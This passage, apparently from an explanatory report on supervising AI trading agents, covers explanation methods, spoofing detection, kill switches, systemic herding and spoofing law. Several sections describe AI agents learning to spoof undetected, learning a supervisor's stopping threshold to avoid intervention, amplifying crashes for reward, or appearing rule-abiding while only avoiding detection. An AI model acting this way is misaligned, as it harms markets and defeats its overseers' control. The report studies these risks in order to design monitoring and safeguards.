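½ [ f(book) − f(neither) ] + ½ [ f(both) − f(price rise) ] = ½ × 120 + ½ × 160 = 140

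The same calculation gives the price rise a value of 60, and the two values add up to the full order of 200. The calculation takes four runs of the network for two signals, but it would take 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for 300 signals. A method called SHAP therefore runs only a sample of the combinations of signals and estimates the values from those.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) calculated Shapley values for a network that forecasts returns and trading volumes, using Apple shares as an example. The most recent observation mattered most, and past price rises lowered the forecast return, which makes economic sense because very short-term price moves tend to reverse. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied SHAP to an agent that chooses a portfolio and found that the importance of its inputs varied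 with market conditions. It left the question of how real investors would interpret such explanations for later work.

### One explanation, several agents

Hall objects that a single simplified explanation can fit several subtly different models, as the example above shows. Agent A is the one already described, and agents B and C are new.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Buys 200 | Buys 200 | Buys 200 |
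| Only the buy-heavy book | Buys 120 | Buys 80 | Sells 300 |
| Only the price rise | Buys 40 | Does nothing | Sells 380 |
| Neither signal | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Shapley value of the book | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Shapley value of the price rise | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three agents now send the same order, with the same explanation. If the price stopped rising, agent C would suddenly sell 300 shares, although a supervisor would reasonably expect any of the three to buy somewhat less. Agent C's Shapley values don't show the sale because they average large effects in opposite directions.

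*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for most neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. It did not show that they usually fail. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it can give an important input a value of zero. A large value is still a good reason to check an input, but a small one does not prove that the input is harmless.

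Agents trained for the same job can also respond differently to the same inputs. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained market-making agents to withstand errors in their model of the market. These agents responded differently from ordinary ones to volatility, order flow and pressure from their own holdings. A supervisor who knows only which inputs an agent uses therefore cannot tell how it will trade.

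An explanation can also name a factor without showing how it affected the decision. One of the 22 finance professionals interviewed for *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) described credit models whose explanations list "length of employment" as a reason for refusing a loan. The applicant cannot tell whether the time in the job was too long or too short. There is also no correct explanation to compare a model's explanation with. The Geneva banking-law centre CDBF highlights this limitation in its summary of *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

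Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times can work better than calculating Shapley values, provided the user has a specific question. A supervisor who wants to know what agent C does when the price stops rising can remove that signal and see what order the agent places. The Shapley calculation includes this run but averages its result with those of other runs. With 300 inputs, a computer can test the removal of all 44,850 pairs overnight, but it cannot test every larger combination.

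A firm could also trade with a simplified description of its model instead of the model itself. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trained an agent to trade on order book data and then derived a linear policy from it, in which each input has one fixed weight. The linear policy kept most of the information and still made a profit. Trading this way removes the gap Hall worries about between a model and its simplified description, but the firm might make less profit.

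People who work with these models often admit that they cannot explain them. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, 45 of them with users of machine learning. A hedge-fund analyst said that with ten or more layers in a network, "you cannot keep track". *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) found that users of some systems lacked insight into how and why the systems produced their trading rules. In a 2024 Bank of England survey cited by Svetlova and Arnoldi, 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, and 46% only a partial one.

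A firm can test how well a supervisor anticipates the agent's behavior by having the supervisor predict its responses to 20 simulated situations, such as a sudden doubling of the spread, before the firm runs them. This is a more direct measure than asking supervisors whether they understand the agent. If the supervisor gets 18 right before the agent is retrained and 11 right afterward, the firm has released an agent that its supervisor understands less well than the previous version.

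### Misconduct that looks like good performance

Supervisors watch for losses, but misconduct can be profitable. The unauthorised trades of Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings bank in 1995, were very profitable at first, according to ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*. Leeson had to deceive colleagues to continue, but an agent that has learned to spoof need not hide anything, because its results look like skill. In Byrd's simulated market, the spoofing agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted version, and a loss limit would not have stopped it on most days.

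An alarm for unusually high profits would help. If tests predict an average profit of €5,000 a day with a standard deviation of €10,000, a profit above €35,000 deserves the same inquiry as a loss of more than €25,000. The alarm would miss smaller gains. An agent that spoofs 100 times a day for €35 each time adds €3,500 to its daily profit, and about 33 trading days would pass before that increase reached twice the standard error of the average.

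Supervisors can also look for changes in behaviour. Hansen and Borch describe a bank that processes and finances other firms' trades. Its neural network flags trades that depart from a client's usual pattern, and its staff then phone the client to ask whether something is wrong. The head of the team gave the example of a client that normally trades once a second and suddenly makes 10,000 trades in a second. This is a valuable outside check for malfunctions, but it would not flag an agent that has spoofed steadily since its first day, because spoofing is part of that agent's usual pattern.

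Gradual changes are harder to see. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that it is often difficult to step in early enough when a model drifts. Firms use tests such as the population stability index, which compares how often each category occurs before and after a change. For each category, the change in share is multiplied by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and the results are added up. If an agent used to buy 40% of the time, sell 40% and wait 20%, and now buys 50%, sells 30% and still waits 20%, the index is about 0.05, and analysts commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. The index also ignores the order of actions. An agent could start posting large buy orders just before its sales instead of just after them, and the index would stay at zero.

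### Ten thousand alerts

A detector that examines sequences of orders avoids that weakness, but most of its alerts may be false. Suppose an agent produces a million order sequences, 100 of them manipulative. A detector that catches 95% of the manipulative sequences and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 95 manipulative sequences and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Manipulative | Honest |
|---|---|---|
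| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The supervisor receives 10,094 alerts, and only 0.94% are real. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 500 hours. A detector that caught all 100 manipulative sequences would raise the share of real alerts only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alerts come from honest trading. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to almost 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest sequence in 10,500. Byrd's recogniser did better than that, but only against the one hand-written strategy it was trained on.

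The firm has an easier task than a market regulator, which has to find many different offenders. A frozen agent that has learned to spoof will probably do it repeatedly, and one confirmed case is reason enough to stop it. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen alerts, which takes 15 hours, there is a 94% chance that at least one is real. The reviewer still has to recognise it, and there are roughly a hundred false alarms for every real case. The firm can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting a few known examples of spoofing among the alerts.

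### Stopping the agent in time

The fastest trading algorithms react to the order book in microseconds or less. A person who pressed the kill switch a quarter of a second after an alarm would be 250,000 times slower than an algorithm that reacts in one microsecond. In practice, people take much longer because they first have to work out what the alarm means.

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied how one firm makes this decision. Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff, has traded only with machine learning since 2014. It trades mainly in Chicago futures, and its system devises its own strategies. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read internal incident reports. Staff monitor the order book, the system's outstanding orders, the firm's overall risk and the connections that carry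 this information.

In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables linking London to the system. The system kept trading because its server was in the exchange's data centre, but staff lost their fast view of its orders. An automatic alert started a written procedure led by the head of trading. Staff switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch, although they knew of no fault in the trading. When the connection returned about twelve hours later, they checked every order.

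Many firms stop their algorithms after heavy losses, but Tyler Capital stopped its system because staff could no longer watch it properly. The decision took almost 30 minutes, and Knight Capital ruined itself in 45. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, but they conclude that human procedures need to be backed up by automatic ones. Tyler Capital is also a favourable example, because it let Min and Borch use its name, wanted to set a standard for the industry and, they think, had gone further than most firms.

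### Approval, reluctance and fading skill

A firm might try to solve the speed problem by having a person approve the agent's largest orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warns that if the system asks too often, people gradually stop checking what they approve. An agent that sends 50 orders a second sends 1.53 million in a trading day of eight and a half hours. If only the largest 0.1% need approval, the supervisor gets a request every 20 seconds on average. Brunnermeier adds that supervisors need to understand the trades they approve. Someone who cannot tell why the agent wants to make a trade approves it blindly, so the firm has a person to hold liable but has not regained control.

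The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of soft warnings at once is a real example of over-reliance on automation, though Brunnermeier does not measure how often this happens.

Success can also make people reluctant to stop a system. Hansen and Borch found that opaque models can be hard to abandon if they do well on past data. But managers can still reject such a model, at least before it goes live. Hansen and Borch report that senior managers at a large UK hedge fund refused to use a model with ten years of good results on past data because nobody could explain its predictions. The analyst who told them this called it "a shame" because the model was the best the team had built.

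Stopping an agent while it is trading has an immediate cost. Suppose each halt costs €20,000 in lost profit, an unstopped fault would cost €1 million, and one alarm in 20 is real. Over 20 alarms, stopping every time costs €400,000 and saves €1 million, so it is the right policy. But 19 of those 20 halts will seem to have wasted €20,000, so a firm that judges supervisors by each day's profit encourages them to wait when an alarm sounds.

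Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. Brunnermeier compares this to people losing the ability to navigate without GPS, and recommends keeping a separate market for human traders, partly to preserve their expertise. An analyst told Hansen and Borch that traders with a background in mathematics forget it after a couple of years without practice. An analogy and one person's impression are weak evidence. A firm can easily collect better evidence by having staff regularly trade a small order by hand and tracking their costs. If nobody can sell the agent's holdings competently, the firm will hesitate to use its kill switch.

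### Whether good management can prevent accidents

After studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. He called these normal accidents and, as Min and Borch explain, blamed two features of the systems involved. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot quickly follow. In a tightly coupled system, each part's output feeds straight into the next, which leaves little time to intervene. Extra safeguards can increase the danger because they add more interacting parts and make people overconfident.

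A trading agent's safeguards can together leave a firm exposed even when each works as intended. For example, a size check rejects a sale, and the agent, because its policy is frozen, keeps sending the same order. The repeated orders trigger the message limit, staff use the kill switch, and the firm is left with shares it can no longer hedge.

Other researchers reached a more hopeful view by studying what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise lead, whatever their rank. Tyler Capital's response to the cut cables followed this pattern. In 2018 the company also hired a law firm to stage a catastrophic trading failure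 and then question staff as a regulator would. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the failure possible. The lawyers judged the protections "extremely strong", but the company still tightened some of its monitoring.

That exercise is good evidence about failures that staff can imagine, but Perrow was concerned with the ones they can't. The network provider had deliberately laid its two cables far apart. If each failed independently on one day in a thousand, both would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, but a single anchor cut both. Research on high-reliability organisations is also biased because it studied organisations chosen for their good safety records. Most were public bodies with little competition, so they had less reason than a trading firm to keep a profitable system running.

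Perrow claims that safeguards cannot rule out accidents, but a firm cannot infer from this how many they prevent. Both theories support giving people more time. A firm can slow its agent, cap its position and make it pause before large changes of direction. These measures loosen the coupling and help even against failures that nobody has foreseen. They also cost money, especially for a market maker, because faster traders can exploit its outdated quotes.

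### When the agent can predict its supervisor

A learning agent might adapt to its operators, unlike a nuclear plant. Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a situation in which one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first party is repeatedly wrong. This differs from asymmetric information, where one party knows more facts but both describe the world in the same terms.

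Brunnermeier's main example is a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake and only later saw its value. A supervisor who sees a strange order must also decide whether it is a mistake, but while the agent is still trading.

Opacity alone does not create asymmetric understanding. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it works, and Brunnermeier argues that this was acceptable because the drug's effects were stable and it did not adapt to its users. An agent with a narrow task that no longer learns is closer to aspirin in this respect.

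An agent that keeps learning while it trades can learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose its supervisor stops it whenever it cancels more than 90 of its last 100 orders, and every stop reduces its reward. If those episodes enter its training, the agent learns to value the 91st cancellation less and may settle at 90. It has then learned the supervisor's threshold without having any concept of a supervisor. The firm can prevent this by leaving interventions out of the training data, but then the agent doesn't learn that its behaviour was unwanted.

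Brunnermeier describes the scenario as speculative and extreme, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks. The definition also excludes an erratic network that nobody can explain, because the network does not understand anything itself. A frozen agent that only splits up client orders has little chance to learn how its supervisor reacts, so the more immediate danger with such an agent is that people do not understand it.

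### Decisions to make before trading starts

People are better than the agent at judging matters outside its data. A supervisor can learn from a phone call that a data supplier has a fault, or from the news that a company has received a takeover bid. Supervisors can also investigate a sample of alerts, check whether a profit was made honestly and decide whether an agent is fit to restart. This work takes minutes or hours, so the firm should decide in advance what happens in the first few seconds of a problem.

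| Event | Automatic response | Left to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose their live view of the agent's orders | Stop new orders after 30 seconds | Whether a backup view is good enough |
| Trades do not match the agent's orders | Stop at once | Finding the cause |
| Profit or loss falls outside the range seen in tests | Allow only orders that reduce the position | Whether news explains the result |
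| A reviewer confirms a manipulative sequence | Stop the agent and withdraw that version | Whether earlier trades followed the same pattern |
| The supervisor's predictions get worse | Cut the agent's limits by half | What has changed |

The 30 seconds and the halved limits are only examples, and each firm would have to set its own values based on its tests. It should set them while the agent is idle, because someone watching a profitable agent will easily find reasons to make an exception.

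The firm also has to decide who may stop and restart the agent. Anyone on the trading desk should be able to stop it without asking permission, and a false alarm should not count against them. Restarting it should require written evidence of what went wrong and the agreement of someone whose pay does not depend on the agent's profit, because the pressure to switch it back on grows with every hour it is idle.

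## Preparing for many firms' agents reacting to the same shock

A firm's limits, alarms and kill switch apply only to its own agent. If many firms' agents sell after the same bad news, each one can stay within its limits while their combined selling causes a crash.

### How small sales add up

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%. Some agents sell in response, because they have learned to follow trends or because their firms' risk rules call for smaller positions after a loss. If those sales lower prices by another 1%, the new fall triggers sales that lower them by 0.5%, and so on. Each fall is a fraction r of the one before it, in this case 0.5. With a first shock of s, the total fall is

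s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

The total is twice the shock when r is 0.5 and five times the shock when r is 0.8. If r reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

No single firm sets r. Suppose sales of €100 million lower prices by 1%, and each agent sells €1 million of shares for every 1% fall. Each agent then adds 0.01 to r.

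| Agents that sell | r | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 80 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 20% |

A sale of €1 million would pass most firms' limits. But one more agent selling that amount deepens the fall by 0.08 percentage points if 50 others are selling, and by 2.2 points if 90 are. A firm cannot tell from its own agent's behaviour how many others are selling.

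Investors who buy as prices fall reduce r. If they buy €30 million of shares for every 1% fall, they subtract 0.3, which would lower an r of 0.8 to 0.5. But buyers may also withdraw as prices fall. If half the bids in the order book disappear, the same sale moves the price roughly twice as far, so an r of 0.4 becomes 0.8 and the total fall triples.

Firms' own safeguards can increase r. After a heavy loss, a firm can limit its agent to orders that reduce the agent's position. This protects the firm, but an agent that owns shares can then only sell. Stopping the agent completely adds no sales, though it removes any bids the agent had posted.

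### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Ordinary algorithms have already produced this kind of feedback. In their official September 2010 report on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, found that a mutual fund group had started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The group's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

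High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders did about half of all the trading in the contract but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Bids for the contract shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level, and its price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. Meanwhile, buyers had disappeared for many individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

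The selling algorithm followed its rule, but the rule relied on high volume as a sign of many willing buyers. A learning agent could acquire the same rule if high volume and plentiful buyers always went together in its training data.

### Hall's two imagined agents

Hall's 2024 speech was a thought experiment about two agents that could make such crashes worse. Hall stressed that neither was visible in the market at the time.

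The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the market price differs. Initially, this makes prices more accurate. Investors then move their money to Val and similar agents, and human traders who can't match their returns leave the market. Once firms agree on the best way to build such an agent, nobody has a reason to fund a different kind. Hall argues that human traders' limited understanding has a hidden benefit, because they miss different things and so do not all make the same mistake at once.

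Crowding also encourages borrowing. If a trade earns 2%, a fund has to hold positions worth five times its capital to earn 10%. If competition cuts the profit to 0.5%, the fund needs positions worth twenty times its capital to earn the same return. A 5% loss on those positions would wipe it out, compared with a 20% loss before. Hall compares this to the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners and which nearly collapsed in 1998. LTCM had left turbulent periods such as 1987 out of its risk calculations.

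The second agent, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If it predicts that they will keep selling a share that is already cheap, it sells too. Hall is more worried that Flo might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start to amplify shocks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach an agent to help cause a crash. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on a calm day and 20 on a crash day. Selling aggressively today reduces its reward by 0.5 but raises the chance of a crash tomorrow from 1% to 6%. The expected gain is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, or about 0.86 with a discount factor of 0.9. This exceeds the 0.5 loss, so the agent learns to sell. The incentive could go unnoticed until a shock, because aggressive selling achieves nothing on normal days.

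Hall is cautiously optimistic that firms could train Flo to follow the regulatory rule book. The firms would then have to test whether the agent follows the rules or has only learned to avoid being caught. Dou's planning agents together pushed prices past their true value and sold to trend-followers. They are the closest experimental counterpart to Flo, though their designers had given them the ability to plan.

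### A simulated run on a fund

Val's weakness is that similar agents may all leave at the same time. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues in the European Central Bank's research series, tested how two kinds of AI investor behave in a run on a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them decide whether to leave early or stay. An investor who leaves gets €1, but the fund has to sell €1.25 of its assets to pay that €1, and those who stay bear the cost. What remains in the fund then earns a return that depends on the strength of the economy, a number θ between 0 and 1. Each euro grows to 2θ. If W investors leave, everyone who stays receives

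2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

With θ at 0.6, staying pays €1.20 if nobody leaves and €0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. The break-even point is 20 departures. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a full run and no run are both possible in theory.

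Thirty Q-learning agents, trained for 500,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1, all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, and some left while others stayed when θ was in the range where either outcome was possible. Their written reasoning gave almost exactly the right break-even points, but they disagreed about what the others would do, even though all had received the same instructions.

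Anand and colleagues then replaced the steady return with a gamble that had the same average. The fund doubled its money with probability θ and otherwise lost everything. The language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning agents withdrew from sound funds and switched to staying only when θ reached about 0.85.

When θ is 0.8, staying is worth €1.60 on average if everyone stays, and €1.05 even if all the others leave. But every default multiplies an agent's estimate of the value of staying by 0.9. Five defaults in a row would lower it from €1.60 to €0.94, which is less than the certain €1 from leaving. The chance of such a run is only about one in 3,100, but a long training period gives it many chances to occur. An agent that has stopped exploring will then no longer try staying, so its estimate is never corrected. Because a default hits every agent that stayed, many agents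 make the same error at once.

Dou and colleagues call this flaw over-pruning. In Yang's simulations of currency attacks, it made markets calmer because the cautious choice was to do nothing, whereas in a fund run the cautious choice is to withdraw. A firm should therefore check what its agent's cautious choice is, and what would happen if every other agent made the same one.

The size of the bias depended on the design. When investors recovered €0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switch to staying occurred about 20 percentage points lower. A lower learning rate only postponed the run. When all the investors could leave and the fund could run out of cash, the bias worsened, and the switch rose to about 0.95.

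The experiment is good evidence that the type of AI matters, but it does not show how likely a real run is. These agents used tables, had no market price to react to, and learned only from their own payoffs. A deep reinforcement learning agent that trades in an order book has much more information, and a competent firm would probably notice an agent that kept choosing €1 over €1.60.

### How alike agents have to be

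Agents can cause trouble together even if they are not identical. Suppose 100 agents each have daily net orders that average zero, with a standard deviation of €1 million. If the agents trade independently, most of their orders cancel out and the total has a standard deviation of €10 million. That figure rises to €71 million if the correlation between any two agents is 0.5, and to €100 million if they all trade identically. Each agent's own record looks the same in all three cases. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that agents that each pass an individual audit can still form a dangerously fragile market if they respond to common factors.

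Different AI systems can make highly correlated errors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters together were only as informative as about 1.4 independent ones. By the standard formula for equally correlated errors, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), this implies a correlation of about 0.68. Those forecasters were language models, and there is no comparable figure for firms' reinforcement learning agents. The paper also feeds measured decisions by language models into a simulated market to find how many correlated agents it takes to cause a crash. It tests the controls that market rules require, none of which appeared in the academic trading systems it examined.

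Correlation between agents on ordinary days can also understate the risk that they will react alike to a shock. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) models agents that encode the market in similar ways and so neglect the same signals. Their forecasts may differ on average but converge under stress. In the model, the market becomes fragile before the agents are identical, because differences in risk appetite and learning speed offer only limited protection.

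In 2025, the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann modelled AI's effect on crises with a global game, in which each investor receives a slightly different signal about the economy and has to guess what the others will do. According to Anand and colleagues' summary of the model, AI can make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt because AI systems process information better, share data sources and act quickly.

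In Anand and colleagues' fund model, if each investor's signal about θ can be wrong by up to 0.05, the share who leave in theory rises from none to all as θ falls by 0.10. If the error is at most 0.01, a fall of only 0.02 has the same effect. With the larger error, a 0.02 fall within the 0.10 range would make only a further fifth of investors leave. More accurate agents may therefore give regulators less warning, because fewer investors leave early by mistake.

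### Evidence from real funds

Researchers have looked for herding in real data, so far without a clear result. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares US investment advisers that disclose in public filings that they use AI with advisers that do not. If AI makes funds alike, the returns of the first group's funds should move together more closely, and those funds should sell more of the same assets in a crisis.

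Returns moved together slightly less in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Its sales during crises overlapped slightly more, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Even the sorting of advisers into groups was unreliable. When Meng and Chen had a second AI model apply the same rule to the same filings, its agreement with the first had a kappa of 0.342, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, that kappa means the two models agreed on about 74% of filings. With the second model's labels, the finding that AI users' returns moved together less became statistically significant. The estimated increase in holdings that differ from a benchmark also fell from 228% to 28% when Meng and Chen used a different benchmark.

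The researchers conclude that their data don't show which advisers adopted AI or which ones share a model. An adviser that mentions AI may use it only to summarise documents, and one that trades with AI may not disclose it. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against herding among trading agents.

### Why agents might make markets safer

Hall accepts that Val and similar agents might form a market as diverse as today's. They could use different data, have different settings and aim for profits over different periods. Hall thinks it quite possible that AI will add diversity and resilience at first and reduce them only later.

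The fund experiment supports part of this argument. Without default risk, small differences in the signals Q-learning agents received prevented an all-or-nothing run, so some left while others stayed. Disagreement between the language models had a similar effect. However, when signals were precise and the fund could default, the Q-learning agents left at almost every level of θ.

Agents can also do the buying that brings r down. An agent that recognises a price as too low can buy within milliseconds, and a market maker with better forecasts may keep quoting while its rivals withdraw. Whether agents calm or destabilise a market depends on how many of them still buy when prices are falling fast. That number is hard to predict from how they behave on calm days.

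Their numbers also appear to be small so far. But r depends on the amount sold, so a few large firms could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

### The Bank of England's position

Hall told the UK parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Commons reported that Hall nevertheless listed herding and closer links between key sectors, such as trading in government bonds, as possible risks to monitor. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it with the firms first and then with regulators.

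According to Computer Weekly, the committee said in January 2026 that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA exposed the public to potentially serious harm. The Bank rejected that description in a letter published in April and said it was using scenarios and simulations to test whether herding by AI agents could amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

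Breeden (2026) said in a 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

Project Logos, the Bank's joint study with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, puts agents based on language models into a simulated market to test which features of an agent's design cause herding. Its results may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning, because in the fund experiment default risk made the Q-learning agents withdraw from sound funds but hardly affected the language models. The Bank would have to test reinforcement learning agents separately.

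According to Jakubowski, Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of agents. It added that shared technologies and suppliers were making the financial system more interconnected.

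The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of AI agents in systemically important functions is still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, and noted that harm could arise even if every system does what its owner intended. In a joint survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how many agents trade.

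The Bank's language has become more urgent since October 2025, but its assessment of current risks has changed less. It has not reported that learning agents have made any sell-off worse. The *Financial Stability Report* does describe the same kind of feedback among hedge funds, whose sales to reduce their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

### Trading halts

A market-wide halt is the most direct way to interrupt a feedback loop. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A halt gives people time to check the news and cancel bad orders, and gives new buyers time to arrive. If none arrive, the feedback is just as strong when trading resumes, and the fall continues.

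Traders may also rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Both halts were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

A learning agent could acquire this habit by itself. If its training includes halts that leave it holding falling shares, it will learn to assign a low value to states just above the threshold and sell before the price reaches it. An agent trained without halts is unpredictable when trading resumes and its inputs are out of date. Firms should therefore train and test their agents with halts at varying thresholds.

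Breeden asked whether markets need a new safeguard that would restrict or halt everyone's trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. The question is under study, and the Bank has not proposed such a rule. Exchanges could halt everyone's trading without new information about who uses AI. Halting only AI agents would let other traders continue, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and the halt could remove the main buyers when they are most needed. Anand and colleagues favour safeguards that work regardless of the type of AI.

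### What a firm can test, and what needs a regulator

A firm can measure how much its own agent adds to a fall by running it in a simulated market with substitutes for other firms' agents. The firm applies a 2% shock and records how far the price drops. If the price drops by 5% in total, r is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The firm can repeat the run with its agent removed, with ten copies of the agent, and with half the usual bids in the order book. If the fall deepens sharply as the number of copies rises, the agent would be dangerous in a market full of similar ones.

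To look for an agent like Flo, the firm can adapt its test for pump-and-dump trading. It can run the same crash with and without the agent, then revalue the agent's trades at the prices from the run without it. If most of the agent's profit disappears, the agent was earning that money by deepening the crash. Hall recommends searching for the shocks that produce the worst behaviour, because a network that reacts sensibly to a 2% fall and a 4% fall may not react sensibly to a 3% fall. The firm should repeat these tests after every retraining.

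A firm can also make its agent less likely to join a rush to sell by borrowing less, so that falling prices don't force it to sell, and by capping the share of market volume the agent may sell in any minute. The cap should depend on the bids available as well as on volume, because the selling program involved in the 2010 flash crash set its pace by volume alone.

But a firm that makes its agent wait may sell at a worse price than its rivals. If a 2% shock turns into a 10% fall, the first sellers lose about 2% and the last lose 10%. All the firms might be better off with slower agents, yet each has a reason to keep its own agent fast, so a common rule would have to come from a regulator or an exchange.

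Only a regulator can add up the firms' reactions. It could give every large firm the same scenario and ask how much its agent would sell after price falls of 1%, 3% and 5%. In the example with 80 agents, each firm would report a harmless sale of €1 million for a 1% fall, and the regulator would find that r was 0.8. The regulator should then tell the firms how far these sales would push prices down and ask again, since agents may react differently in the second round. The Bank of England has run multi-round exercises of this kind with market participants, and Breeden says AI makes them more important.

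A regulator also needs to know which firms depend on the same model or supplier. Anand and colleagues call for firms to report what type of AI they use and how they trained it. Meng and Chen would add the date each system went live, where its model came from, which decisions it influences and how often people override it. With these records, a regulator could check whether firms that share a model sell the same assets at the same time.

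## Assigning legal responsibility for what the agent does

When an agent's trading harms others, a regulator or court has to decide who is legally responsible. Suppose a firm trains an agent only to make a profit, and the agent learns to spoof by posting large buy orders and cancelling them after a sale. The agent starts trading on 1 March. Nobody at the firm intended it to spoof, and nobody knows it does until 15 March, when a compliance officer reads an alert and confirms the pattern. The firm stops the agent on 20 March.

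### Intent in US law

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and similar contracts, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". In its guidance on the Act, the CFTC (2013) wrote that a violation requires intent "beyond recklessness", so accidental, negligent or reckless trading is not spoofing. The regulator must prove that the trader intended to cancel, but not that the trader meant to deceive anyone or move the price. A single instance can be a violation.

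Before 15 March, nobody at the firm has that intent. The agent's network assigns a high value to cancelling the orders, but a court cannot convict a network. Intent was easier to prove against Michael Coscia, whom a US jury convicted in 2015 in the first criminal trial for spoofing. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy", whereas an agent that learns its own policy is given no such instruction.

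After 15 March, the compliance officer knows that the agent will cancel its large buy orders. A prosecutor could argue that the firm adopted the intent to cancel by leaving the agent running for five more days. The defence would reply that knowing what a program will do is different from intending it. No court appears to have ruled on this question for a learning agent.

Two neighbouring bans in the same part of the Act are easier to enforce:

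| Banned conduct | State of mind the CFTC must prove |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel |

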